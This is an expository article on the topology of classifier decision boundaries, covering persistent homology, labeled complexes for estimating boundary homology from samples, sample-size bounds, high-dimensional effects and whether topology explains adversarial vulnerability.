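# The Topology of Classifier Decision Boundaries and Adversarial Vulnerability

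## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and homology

A classifier is a function that assigns every possible input a label from a fixed list. For photographs, the labels might be "dog" and "horse". The inputs that receive the same label form a region of the space of all inputs, and the surfaces where these regions meet make up the classifier's decision boundary. Topology is the study of the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of its pieces and holes. Researchers have counted the pieces and holes of decision boundaries and several related objects, hoping to learn how hard a classification problem is, which neural network suits it, and why trained networks fail as they do.

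A network that classifies ordinary images accurately will often mislabel them after a change too small for a person to notice. This adversarial vulnerability clearly depends on where the decision boundary lies, since an image changes label only by crossing it. It is much less clear whether the vulnerability also depends on the boundary's topology, and the answer depends partly on definitions, which vary between papers in this area.

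### Regions, boundaries and small changes

For an input x, a neural network with k labels computes k scores, f_1(x) to f_k(x), and outputs the label with the highest score. The decision region of label i is the set of inputs that receive label i. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two scores tie for the highest. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines a boundary for each pair of labels i and j, as the set where f_i(x) = f_j(x). The definitions agree when there are two labels, but with more, parts of the pairwise boundary can lie where a third label outscores both, and crossing it there does not change the output. Two-label classifiers often have a single score F(x), and the boundary is then the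 set where F(x) = 0.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that alters its label. This length is usually Euclidean, though other measures are in use.

A toy classifier takes two coordinates and assigns label 1 or 2, whichever has the higher score, where the scores are f_1(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and f_2(x) = 5. At the point (1, 0.6) the scores are 5.4 and 5, so the label is 1. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, and the point is 0.4/√(3² + 4²) = 0.08 away from it. A step of length 0.1 directly towards the line ends at (0.94, 0.52), where f_1 is 4.9 and the label is 2. If the correct label is still 1, the new point is an adversarial example. A step of the same length parallel to the line, to (1.08, 0.54), leaves both scores unchanged,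 so whether a step changes the label depends on its direction as well as its size.

High dimension makes this worse. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, where each weight is +1 or −1. Shifting every pixel by only 0.01 in the direction that increases the score raises it by 100.

The exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is infeasible to compute for a deep network. Paiton and colleagues approximate it by using optimisation to search for a short perturbation that gives some wrong label a higher score than the right one. The length of the perturbation found is an upper bound on the distance, because the optimiser may have missed a shorter one.

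### Counting pieces and holes

Homology describes the connected pieces and holes of a shape in each dimension, and the Betti numbers count them. β0 is the number of connected pieces, β1 the number of independent loops that do not bound any patch of the shape, and β2 the number of enclosed cavities.

A circle has β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. A sphere, meaning the hollow surface, has Betti numbers (1, 0, 1) because it is one piece, every loop on it bounds a patch of surface, and it encloses one cavity. The surface of a torus, a hollow doughnut, has (1, 2, 1). One of its two loops runs around the central hole and the other runs around the tube, and neither bounds a patch of the surface. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) lists the Betti numbers of a solid torus, a filled doughnut, as (1, 1, 0). The loop around the tube now bounds a disc inside the solid, and there is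 no cavity.

Computers calculate these numbers using linear algebra on simplicial complexes, which are shapes made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. A set of edges is a cycle if every corner touches an even number of them. In a triangle with no interior, the only non-empty cycle is all three edges together. It doesn't bound a filled triangle, so β1 = 1. If the interior is added, the cycle bounds it and β1 drops to 0. In general, β_k is the number of independent k-dimensional cycles minus the number of independent ones that bound (k+1)-dimensional pieces.

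A small change in a shape can abruptly change its Betti numbers. Naitzat and colleagues give the example of a pinprick in a sphere, which barely alters the geometry but reduces β2 from 1 to 0 because the surface no longer encloses a cavity. The problem is worse for a finite sample of points, where moving one point can change the estimated Betti numbers.

### From points to a persistence diagram

Nobody has a usable formula for the decision boundary of a large network, so researchers estimate its homology from a finite set of points. They usually do this with the Vietoris-Rips complex. For a chosen scale t, the complex joins every two points within distance t of each other and fills in a triangle, tetrahedron or higher simplex whenever every pair of its corners is joined. Persistent homology repeats this at every scale and records the scales at which each feature appears (its birth) and disappears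 (its death).

Six points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 illustrate the procedure. Neighbouring points are 1 apart, points separated by one other point are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart, and opposite points are 2 apart.

| Scale t | What enters the complex | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | six separate points | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | the six sides of the hexagon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.73 | chords between next-but-one points, with eight triangles | 1 | 0 | 1 |
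| 2 | the three long diagonals and everything they complete | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At scale 1, five of the six connected components die by merging, and a loop is born. The loop dies at 1.73, when new triangles fill it in. Between these scales, the complex has the same Betti numbers as the circle the points came from. Just above 1.73, the eight triangles form the surface of an octahedron, so the complex has a cavity even though all six points lie in a plane. This cavity is an artefact of the construction. It lasts until scale 2, which gives it a lifetime of 0.27, compared with 0.73 for the loop.

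The persistence diagram plots each feature as a point whose coordinates are its birth and death scales. Here it has five points at (0, 1), one piece that never dies, a loop at (1, 1.73) and a cavity at (1.73, 2). Features with short lifetimes sit close to the diagonal, where birth equals death, and analysts usually treat them as noise. This is sensible for recovering a dataset's overall shape but may be a poor choice for studying attacks, because a small pocket of wrongly labelled inputs would also produce a short-lived feature.

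Ballester and colleagues compare diagrams using the bottleneck distance, among other measures. A matching pairs the points of one diagram with those of the other, and any point may be paired with the diagonal instead. The bottleneck distance is the largest shift in either coordinate that a matching requires, minimized over all matchings. If a seventh point appears 0.1 outside one of the six, it adds a piece that is born at 0 and dies at 0.1, and the rest of the diagram stays the same. Moving (0, 0.1) to the diagonal at (0.05, 0.05) shifts each coordinate by 0.05, so the bottleneck distance is 0.05. If the seventh point had destroyed the loop, the loop's point in the diagram would have had to move to the diagonal, a shift of half its lifetime, or about 0.37.

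Scales are not directly comparable between papers. The survey's t is the distance between two points, whereas Naitzat and colleagues join points within 2ε of each other, so all the numbers above would halve in their notation. The amount of computation also rises quickly with the number of points. A thousand points have about 166 million possible triangles, and in 2020 Naitzat and colleagues judged the full calculation largely infeasible for standard image collections.

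### A ring and its boundary

Let class A be the ring of points in the plane whose distance r from the origin is between 1 and 2. Class B is the rest of the plane, both inside and outside the ring. The score F = (r − 1)(2 − r) is positive on A and negative on B, so a classifier that outputs A when F is positive has the circles r = 1 and r = 2 as its decision boundary. Each circle contributes one connected piece and one loop.

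| Set | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (the ring) | 1 | 1 |
| Class B in the plane (disc and exterior) | 2 | 1 |
| Class B with a point at infinity added | 2 | 0 |
| Boundary (two circles) | 2 | 2 |

The ring has the same Betti numbers as a single circle, because thickening a circle or a sphere does not change its Betti numbers. Ergen and Grillo (2023) use this general fact in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. The exterior also has a loop, which runs around the ring and cannot shrink to a point without crossing it.

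The boundary's numbers match neither class, but they follow from the two together. *The Extended Persistent Homology Transform of manifolds with boundary* (2022), a mathematical paper about comparing shapes, contains a convenient form of the relation. Let M be a bounded region together with its boundary ∂M, and let L be the rest of a large closed ball around M. Then

β_k(M) + β_k(L) = β_k(∂M) for k > 0, and

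β0(M) + β0(L) = β0(∂M) + 1.

The proof uses the Mayer-Vietoris sequence, which relates the homology of a union to the homology of its two parts and their overlap. Here the parts are M and L. Their overlap is ∂M, and their union is a ball, which is a single piece with no holes. For the ring, the equations are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 2 + 1.

Many authors prefer to add a single point at infinity, which turns d-dimensional space into a d-dimensional sphere. In the plane, this makes the exterior of the ring a disc, so its loop disappears. The relation β_k(boundary) = β_k(A) + β_k(B) still holds for every k strictly between 0 and d − 1, and degree 0 keeps its correction of one. In degree d − 1, the boundary has one more hole than the two regions together, because the sphere itself has a hole. For the ring in the plane, d − 1 = 1, so β_1 of the boundary is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

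Both versions need a boundary that is compact, which for a surface in ordinary space means closed and of finite extent. A network's decision boundary may not be compact; the straight line in the toy example above extends infinitely. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) handles such cases by attaching a vertex at infinity to the boundary itself. The same paper constructs two networks, each with two inputs and four hidden units, whose hidden units switch on and off in the same combinations across the plane. One has a bounded decision boundary and the other an unbounded one, so even a complete list of those combinations does not determine the boundary's topology.

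The relation also shows that the boundary's Betti numbers do not determine how many pieces each class has. A boundary made of three circles has β0 = 3 and β1 = 3 whether the circles are side by side or nested inside one another. When they are side by side, one class has three pieces and the other has one, but when they are nested, each class has two.

### Four things that papers call "the topology"

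Papers on classifiers use "decision boundary" for at least four different objects, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Some work studies the topology of the data classes, that is, of the shape from which the examples of one label presumably come. *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (2018) uses homology to measure how complicated a dataset is, and compares it with the homology of what networks learn. Ballester and colleagues remark that a perfect classifier's regions must have the same homology as the true classes. That holds when every input has a true label. Real data leave most of the input space empty, and a classifier can assign any label there without making an error on the data. Suppose class A consists of two separate clusters and class B of a third cluster off to one side, so that a straight line separates the classes. The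 data of class A then have β0 = 2, while the region labelled A is a half-plane with β0 = 1.

The topology of the decision regions is a property of the trained classifier over the whole input space. Ergen and Grillo study it for ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They prove that the Betti numbers of the region F ≤ 0 can grow exponentially with network size if depth can also grow, but only polynomially if depth is fixed. The theorem covers what some choice of weights can achieve and leaves open what training usually produces. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines whether a loop drawn inside one region of an image classifier bounds a surface within that region. The paper contrasts this question about a whole region with methods that estimate where the boundary lies near one image.

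*Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (2018) estimates the topology of the decision boundary from labeled samples. It uses labeled complexes, which are networks built only from sample points close to the opposite class.

Finally, some researchers study the topology of a network's activations, the values its units take as it processes an input. Some build an activation graph for a single input, with each edge weighted by the signal it carries. Naitzat and colleagues instead follow a whole class through the layers. In one of their cases the class is five discs in a square, and a network with three units per layer learns to pick them out perfectly. The number of separate pieces falls from 5 to 4, then 2, then 1 through the layers. In the input space, however, the class is still five discs, and the decision boundary still has to go round each of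 them. The claim that networks simplify topology can therefore be true of a classifier's activations without being true of its decision boundary.

### What an explanation would have to do

Adversarial vulnerability depends on distances to the boundary, which Betti numbers do not measure, so a classifier can become more fragile without any change in topology. If the ring's outer radius shrinks from 2 to 1.02, every input labelled A lies within 0.01 of the boundary, but all the Betti numbers in the table stay the same. Topology can also change with almost no effect on vulnerability. Adding a pocket of class B, of radius 0.001, inside the original ring at a distance of 0.01 from the inner circle raises the boundary's β0 and β1 from 2 to 3, but no input's boundary distance falls by more than about 0.01. Any correlation between topology and vulnerability in trained networks would therefore be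 an empirical fact about training, and would need evidence.

Persistent homology does keep track of size, which makes it a more promising predictor of vulnerability but also easier to misread. Suppose we sample many points on both of the ring's circles and increase the scale. If the ring has width w, the two circles merge at a scale close to w, so the persistence diagram has a long-lived component at about (0, w). An input in the middle of the ring is w/2 from the boundary. The diagram would therefore predict quite well which rings are fragile, but only by restating in topological terms a width that could be measured directly.

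If the topology of decision boundaries explains adversarial vulnerability, then topology measured before any attack should predict which classifiers will prove vulnerable, even among classifiers with similar accuracy and architecture. Changing the topology should also change vulnerability. This second condition is harder to check, because almost any procedure that adds or removes a piece of the boundary also moves the rest of it.

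Geometric measures of the decision boundary are the standard against which topological ones should be judged. Paiton and colleagues measured how adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples so as to resist them, changes the boundary around test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter, and the training method affected both properties more than architecture or test accuracy did. Boundary distance is tied to vulnerability by definition, since an input is vulnerable to small changes when it lies close to the boundary, but a topological quantity need not be related to vulnerability at all. A topological statistic that separates adversarial inputs from ordinary ones after an attack may be a useful detector, but it does not predict which classifiers an attack will fool,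 and changing it need not make any classifier safer.

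## Recovering a boundary's homology from labelled points

Persistent homology needs points on or near the shape being studied, but a labelled dataset doesn't provide them for a decision boundary. It contains examples of classes A and B, and the boundary lies somewhere between them, often in regions with no examples. To count the boundary's pieces and holes, we must first infer its location from the labels.

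Bisection can find points on a trained classifier's decision boundary. It starts with two inputs that the classifier labels differently, computes the label at their midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Twenty steps locate a crossing on a segment of length 1 to within a millionth. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) use this method to find boundary points of image networks in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. Bisection requires a classifier to query, which a dataset alone does not provide. Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, Kush Varshney and Krishnan Mody give a method that needs only labelled points in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, which they posted in 2018 and presented at ICML in 2019. The method applies both to a dataset with its true labels and to a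 classifier's predictions on test inputs, and the paper uses it on both to match classifiers to datasets.

### The labeled Čech complex

Let S be the samples of class A and W the samples of class B. For two distances ε and γ, the (ε, γ)-labeled Čech complex contains the simplex on a set of points from S when

1. the balls of radius ε around those points have at least one point in common, and
2. each of those points lies within γ of some point in W.

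The second condition discards every A-point that has no B-point nearby, leaving a band of A-points along the boundary. The first condition builds an ordinary Čech complex on that band, so the B-points are never vertices of the complex. As ε increases with γ fixed, the complex only grows, so it has a persistence diagram.

A Čech complex may fill a triangle at a larger ball radius than the Vietoris-Rips complex does. For three points at distance 1 from one another, the Vietoris-Rips complex fills the triangle at scale t = 1, when balls of radius 0.5 touch in pairs. The Čech complex fills it only at radius ε = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, when all three balls share a point. Checking for a shared point is harder than checking pairwise distances, but a Čech complex always has the same homology as the union of its balls. It therefore cannot contain the spurious cavity that appeared among six points in a plane,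 because a union of discs in the plane has no cavities.

Ramamurthy and colleagues work with both classes because, as with the ring, the boundary's Betti numbers may match those of neither class.

### When the complex has the right homology

The method's guarantee comes from an older result about unlabelled points. *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2004) gives conditions under which a union of balls around sample points has the same homology as the surface the points came from. These conditions involve the reach τ, the largest radius to which a surface can be thickened without overlapping itself. A circle of radius 1 has τ = 1. The two circles of radius 1 and 2 that bound a ring have τ = 0.5, because their thickenings meet halfway between them.

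Suppose that every sample lies within r of the surface and that every point of the surface has a sample within r. Then the union of balls of radius ε can shrink continuously onto the surface, and so has the same homology, if r < (3 − √8)τ ≈ 0.17τ and ε lies strictly between

((r + τ) − √(r² + τ² − 6rτ))/2 and ((r + τ) + √(r² + τ² − 6rτ))/2.

The 2018 preprint prints the upper expression for both ends of the interval, so the original is the one to use.

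The limit on r and the interval for ε both come from one inequality. In the worst arrangement of samples, the proof works when ε² − (r + τ)ε + 2rτ < 0. This quadratic in ε takes negative values only if r² + τ² − 6rτ > 0, which gives the limit on r. The interval for ε is the range between the quadratic's two roots.

For τ = 1 and r = 0.1, the square root is √0.41 ≈ 0.64, so ε must lie between about 0.23 and 0.87. If the surface is a circle of radius 1, balls with radius much smaller than 0.23 may leave gaps or small pockets between neighbouring samples. A sample can lie as close as 0.9 to the centre, so balls of radius 0.9 could reach the centre and start to fill the hole. As r grows, the interval narrows, and it closes at ε ≈ 0.59 when r ≈ 0.17.

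Applying the earlier result to labelled points requires showing that the A-points kept in the complex lie close to the boundary. *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) does this for the boundary of the best possible classifier, the set of inputs for which both labels are equally likely. It assumes that the region where the two classes overlap lies within w of this boundary, and that every point of the boundary has samples of both classes within γ/2. An A-point with a B-point within γ is then at most w + γ from the boundary. If w + γ < (3 − √8)τ, the earlier result applies with r = w + γ. An overlap of w = 0.02 and a threshold of γ = 0.08 would give the r = 0.1 used in the example.

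The preprint of Ramamurthy and colleagues limits only the width of the overlap. A-points from outside the overlap also enter the complex, and the theorem doesn't limit how far they can be from the boundary. *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (2020), by Li and colleagues, inherited this gap, and a referee pointed it out in the reviews that NeurIPS published. In their published reply, Li and colleagues accepted the point, said that it also affected the earlier paper, and repaired the proof by requiring 3r, instead of r, to stay below (3 − √8)τ. The repair keeps the original idea but lowers the limit on r by a factor of three, from 0.17 to 0.057 when τ = 1.

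The reach is a more serious difficulty. Burfitt and colleagues note that a ReLU network has a piecewise linear boundary, made of flat pieces that meet at creases. On the inner side of a crease, the thickenings of the two flat pieces overlap at any radius, however small, so the reach is zero and no r satisfies the condition. Rounding off the creases helps only in part, because a rounding radius of 0.01 means τ is at most 0.01, and the samples must then come within about 0.0017 of the boundary. *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and Fillmore, 2022) improves on the 2004 result by giving the best possible bounds, with separate allowances for noise and for gaps between samples. It covers all sets of positive reach instead of only smooth surfaces, but this still excludes creased surfaces.

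Thin regions have small reach too. When the ring's outer radius shrinks from 2 to 1.02, τ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the samples must be fifty times closer to the boundary. The guarantee is therefore hardest to get for slivers and small pockets, which are the features someone studying attacks would most want to find.

### How many samples the theorem asks for

The proof covers the boundary with small balls and requires each ball to catch at least one sample from each class. Let N be the number of balls in the cover, k the smallest share of a class's probability that falls in any ball, and q the fraction of the data that belongs to that class. With probability at least 1 − δ, no ball stays empty if the sample size n exceeds

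(1/(qk)) · [log(2N) + log(1/δ)]

for both classes. The first factor is the average wait for one particular ball to receive a sample, and the logarithms are the price of filling all of them.

The theorem's sample sizes are large even in the plane. Li and colleagues compare their bounds on a circular boundary inside a 5-by-5 square of evenly spread points. If the circle has radius 1, the classes barely overlap, and γ = 0.17, close to the largest value allowed, the cover needs 74 balls of radius 0.0425, and about one sample in 9,000 falls into the class A half of any given ball. For 90% confidence, the formula gives about 65,000 samples, though a person could draw the circle from a few hundred. The theorem gives a sufficient number, and estimates from much smaller samples may well be right, but they rest on experience with test cases instead of on the proof.

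### The labeled Vietoris-Rips complex

Checking whether many balls share a point is expensive, so Ramamurthy and colleagues compute something simpler, the labeled Vietoris-Rips complex. For a scale θ they build it in three steps:

1. Join two points by an edge if they have opposite labels and lie within θ of each other.
2. Join any two points that have a common neighbour. Every edge from the first step crosses between the classes, so the points joined in this step always have the same label.
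3. Fill in every triangle, tetrahedron or higher simplex whose edges are all present.

Here B-points become vertices, and the complex straddles the boundary instead of lying on one side. A point with no neighbour in the other class stays isolated and is not counted in β0.

In a small example of these steps, eight A-points lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 0.9 and eight B-points lie at the same angles on a circle of radius 1.1, so the boundary is roughly the circle of radius 1. Each A-point is 0.2 from the B-point at the same angle, 0.79 from the B-points one position to either side, and 1.42 from those two positions away.

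For θ between 0.2 and 0.79, the complex is eight separate edges, so β0 = 8. At θ = 0.79, each A-point gains two more B-neighbours. The second step then joins points of the same class up to two positions apart, and the third step fills in the triangles. This gives a closed band with β0 = 1 and β1 = 1, matching the circle. At θ = 1.42, every A-point shares a neighbour with every other A-point, the band fills in, and the loop disappears.

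If we add a copy of the whole arrangement, a tenth of the size and some distance away, its loop lasts from θ = 0.079 to 0.142 and disappears long before the large loop appears. The boundary then consists of two circles, but the complex doesn't have two loops at any value of θ. The small loop also looks like noise because its lifetime is only 0.063, compared with 0.63 for the large one. Hickok (2021) gives the same warning for unlabelled data, where the smaller of two sampled circles has a much shorter lifetime although both are real features.

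The remedy is a threshold that adapts to the local spacing. For each point z_i, let ρ_i be the distance at which a ball around it first contains k points of the opposite class. The locally scaled version joins opposite-class points z_i and z_j when

‖z_i − z_j‖ ≤ κ√(ρ_iρ_j),

and the scale that varies is now κ, a pure number. With k = 3 in the example, ρ is 0.79 for every point of the large ring and 0.079 for every point of the small one. Both loops appear at κ = 1 and both disappear at κ ≈ 1.8.

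A locally scaled diagram loses much of the information about widths that an ordinary one keeps. If a whole dataset shrinks by a factor of ten, every ρ shrinks too and the locally scaled diagram does not change, although every boundary distance is now a tenth of what it was. Local scaling therefore gives a cleaner measure of topology, but there is less reason to expect that measure to track how easily an attacker can change a label.

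### Tests on circles

Ramamurthy and colleagues first tried both versions on points in a plane whose boundary consists of two circles, so the correct Betti numbers are β0 = 2 and β1 = 2. They sampled the small disc and the annulus around it more densely than the large ones. With the plain rule, the small circle's loop vanished almost as soon as it formed, and no single scale gave both Betti numbers correctly. With local scaling and k = 5, the complex had the correct Betti numbers from just above κ = 1 to just below 1.2. One hole then closed, and the other a little later, while the two components remained until the test ended at κ = 1.5.

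The second test had 25 circles of five different sizes, and both rules found all 25 loops. Under the plain rule, the loops appeared in five groups of five, at scales of roughly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are the circles' radii. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had trouble choosing a cut-off between real loops and noise. Under the locally scaled rule, the 25 loops clustered together in the diagram, and the only other loop had a lifetime close to zero.

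These tests support local scaling when features differ in size and the sampling density varies with them. But they use plane figures with smooth boundaries and plenty of points on both sides, so they provide little evidence about images. The theory doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns the Čech complex at a single well-chosen scale, while the experiments use the Vietoris-Rips complex, an adaptive threshold and whole persistence diagrams. The NeurIPS meta-review of the later paper noted that the theorem uses a fixed threshold while the algorithm uses an adaptive one, but didn't treat this as a critical flaw. Li and colleagues told another referee that extending the theorem to persistence diagrams was a more fundamental question and outside the scope of their paper.

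### Choosing which points to label

Only points near the boundary enter the complex, so labels for points far away are mostly wasted. Li and colleagues start from unlabelled points and join nearby ones into a graph. They then request labels one at a time, using an existing algorithm called S² (for "shortest shortest path") to choose which point to label next.

S² labels random points until it has two with different labels and a path between them in the graph. Among all paths that join oppositely labelled points, it takes the shortest and queries the point in the middle. If the path has 16 edges, the first query leaves a stretch of 8 edges whose ends have different labels, the next two leave 4 and then 2, and the fourth leaves a single edge. S² deletes this edge from the graph and moves to the next shortest path. When no path joins oppositely labelled points, it goes back to random queries,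 and it stops when the labelling budget runs out. The queried points and their labels then go into the locally scaled complex.

Li and colleagues prove that the labeled Čech complex built from the queried points has the right homology with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of queries exceeds

log(1/[b(1 − √(1 − δ))]) / log(1/(1 − b)) + n·N·h·(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1).

Here n is the number of unlabelled points, which must be large enough to satisfy a bound like the one in the previous theorem. The first term accounts for the random queries, and b is the fraction of points that lie in the smallest same-label cluster of the graph. In the second term, N is the number of balls of radius w + γ needed to cover the boundary, and h is an upper limit on the probability that a point falls in any one ball. The product n·N·h therefore bounds the number of points near the boundary, and the last factor is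 the maximum number of queries that repeatedly halving a path can take.

The bound implies a saving in labels only when the points near the boundary are a small fraction of the total. For the circle of radius 1 in the 5-by-5 square, it requires about 71,000 unlabelled points and allows for 88,000 queries, more than labelling every point would take. For a circle of radius 0.1, it requires about 7 million points, all of which still have to be collected, but allows for 125,000 queries, less than 2% of that number. This agrees with Li and colleagues' report that the advantage over random labelling is greatest for small τ and small w.

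In their experiment on synthetic data, 2,000 points surround a boundary made of two circles. They measured success by the bottleneck distance between the diagram for loops from the queried points and the one from all 2,000 labelled points. This distance fell faster with S² than with random labelling, and reached zero once S² had labelled about half the points. The result is weakened by two choices: the authors set the scale as if they already knew the boundary, and they used the estimate from the full dataset as the target. The experiment therefore shows that half the labels can reproduce that estimate, but not how good the estimate is.

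They ran the same comparison on three real tasks: genuine against forged banknotes, 1s against 8s from MNIST's handwritten digits, and cars against ships from CIFAR-10. At first, S² came closer to the full-data diagram than random labelling did, but the gap shrank as more points were labelled. CIFAR-10 had many more loops than the other two, which fits its higher error rates. One referee pointed out that topology plays no part in choosing which points to label, since S² finishes before the homology calculation begins.

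Li and colleagues also mention that an attacker who can learn the shape of a model's boundary from few queries might design better adversarial attacks. The useful part for an attacker would probably be the path halving, which finds places where the label changes. Li and colleagues do not test whether knowing the number of loops would help further.

### The sample grows exponentially with dimension

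All the successful tests above have one-dimensional boundaries. In general, the boundary of a classifier with D inputs has dimension D − 1, and any method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with that dimension. Balakrishnan, Rinaldo and colleagues prove this with a simple construction in *Tight Lower Bounds for Homology Inference* (2013).

Suppose a surface consists of m separate spheres, each of dimension d and radius τ, with centres 4τ apart inside a cube of side 1, so that m is about (1/(4τ))^d. Removing one sphere at random lowers β0 by one, but the only evidence of this is that no sample ever lands on the missing sphere. Telling the two cases apart reliably requires hitting every sphere at least once, which takes about m·log m samples (the coupon collector's problem). The number of samples needed therefore grows like (1/τ^d)·log(1/τ^d). The union-of-balls estimate comes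 within a constant factor of this limit, although the constant may depend on the dimensions.

With τ = 1/8, two spheres fit along each axis and m = 2^d:

| Dimension d | Spheres | Samples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 110 |
| 7 | 128 | 620 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7,100 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 15 million |
| 783 (boundary for MNIST images) | about 10^236 | about 10^238 |

This is a worst case. A nearly flat boundary is much easier to recover, and a researcher who knew in advance that it was nearly flat would need few samples, but would also have no reason to estimate its homology. The worst case is relevant to adversarial examples because a missed sphere encloses a pocket in which the classifier gives a different label, and the estimated homology would be the same with or without that pocket.

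Ramamurthy and colleagues run their calculation on about 1,000 images per class. It takes under a minute on one processor core, partly because they allow each point at most 20 neighbours. They compute only β0 and β1, which limits what the result can show as much as the sample size does. If class A filled a ball in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, its boundary would be a sphere of dimension 783, with β0 = 1, β783 = 1 and every other Betti number zero. A flat boundary also has β0 = 1 and β1 = 0, so the two estimates would agree even though only the first boundary completely encloses a class.

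Computing higher Betti numbers would not fix the estimate for larger images. A Vietoris-Rips complex needs at least 2k + 2 points to have a hole of dimension k, such as the six vertices of an octahedron for k = 2. A complex built on two thousand images therefore cannot have a hole of dimension 1,000 or more. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so showing that a boundary in that space encloses a region would take at least 6,144 points in an exact arrangement.

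An estimate from 1,000 images per class is best understood as a statistic of those images. It measures how examples of the two classes interleave, in how many separate places they come close to each other, and whether those places link up into rings. It can be used to compare two datasets of the same size, and it might predict something useful, as both papers claim it does for choosing among pre-trained classifiers. It does not count the holes in the classifier's boundary, and there is no proof that it would approach that count at any sample size a laboratory could collect.

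### Distances that look alike

High dimension also makes the distances used to build all these complexes less informative. Burfitt and colleagues recall a classical theorem that, for random points under mild conditions, the gap between the largest and smallest pairwise distances shrinks to zero relative to the smallest as the number of coordinates grows. If all distances are nearly equal, all edges appear at nearly the same scale, so few features persist over a wide range of scales.

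Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, study a fixed number of points whose true structure involves only a few coordinates. They add independent noise of variance ν to each of d coordinates and prove that, as d grows, the bottleneck distance between the true and observed Vietoris-Rips diagrams grows like √(2νd)/4 for connected components. For loops and higher-dimensional features, the distance stays bounded but does not go to zero. The observed features still drift ever further from the true ones, while staying within a bounded distance of the diagonal.

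The six points around a circle of radius 1 show why. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate would barely move them in the plane. In 3,072 coordinates, it adds about 61 to every squared distance, so the distances of 1, 1.73 and 2 become 7.90, 8.03 and 8.09. The loop's lifetime falls from 0.73 to about 0.13. The noise also makes each distance vary randomly by about 0.1, so the loop is effectively lost.

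Hiraoka and colleagues propose first reducing the data to a few coordinates with a normalized form of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They prove that, for Gaussian noise, the error then stays bounded as d grows. Their proof also shows that noise dominates the reduced points in the limit, so the diagram can be badly wrong even though the error is bounded.

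Real images differ from circles with independent noise added to every pixel, so how far the argument applies to them has to be tested. Burfitt and colleagues compute the relative gap for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and get about 10, which they call relatively small beside 55.4, the largest possible distance between two images. This comparison is odd because the relative gap is a ratio and 55.4 is a length. A better comparison is with 50,000 points scattered uniformly in the same space, for which the relative gap is only about 0.14. By this measure, distances between CIFAR-10 images are far less alike than distances between random points. One pair of near-duplicate images could account for much of the difference, though, because the ratio depends on the single closest pair.

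The usual reply to all these objections is that real images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, near a surface of much lower dimension. If so, the relevant exponent is the dimension of that surface. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) supports this principle. In its estimates, how quickly the error falls depends on the dimension of the sampled shape, and the dimension of the surrounding space affects only the constants. In the example tabulated above, about 1,000 samples would be enough for seven dimensions but not for ten.

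Neither Ramamurthy and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measure the dimension or the reach for their image data. When a referee asked Li and colleagues to estimate such quantities on real data, they answered that the assumptions were standard in the literature. The reply is plausible, but nobody has checked whether the assumptions hold for the datasets these methods were applied to.

Even if images lie on a low-dimensional surface, the classifier's boundary still has dimension D − 1. Only its intersection with that surface has low dimension, and a sample of images can at best reveal the topology of this intersection. An adversarial change can leave the surface in any of thousands of other directions and cross the boundary at a point with no ordinary images nearby, where these complexes have no vertices.

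## Choosing an architecture from the homology of the data

Even a rough estimate of a dataset's homology could help before training a classifier. If one class forms a ring, a classifier that makes no errors needs a ring-shaped decision region, so a network too small to produce one isn't worth training. In *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, William Guss and Ruslan Salakhutdinov measure the homology of the data and then pick the smallest network able to express it, where size means depth (the number of hidden layers) and width (the number of units in a layer).

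### What happens when a network is too small

The method relies on a theorem. Suppose two classes fill the whole input space, and no network of a given architecture has a region with the same homology as the positive class. Then every network of that architecture misclassifies some inputs, however it is trained. This is because, as noted earlier, a perfect classifier's regions have the same homology as the true classes.

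The theorem puts no lower limit on the number of errors. For example, suppose a class fills the ring between radius 1 and radius 2, and a network's region is this ring with a slit of width 0.01 cut across it. The slit reduces β1 from 1 to 0, so the topology is wrong, but it covers only about 0.1% of the ring's area and would barely change the test error.

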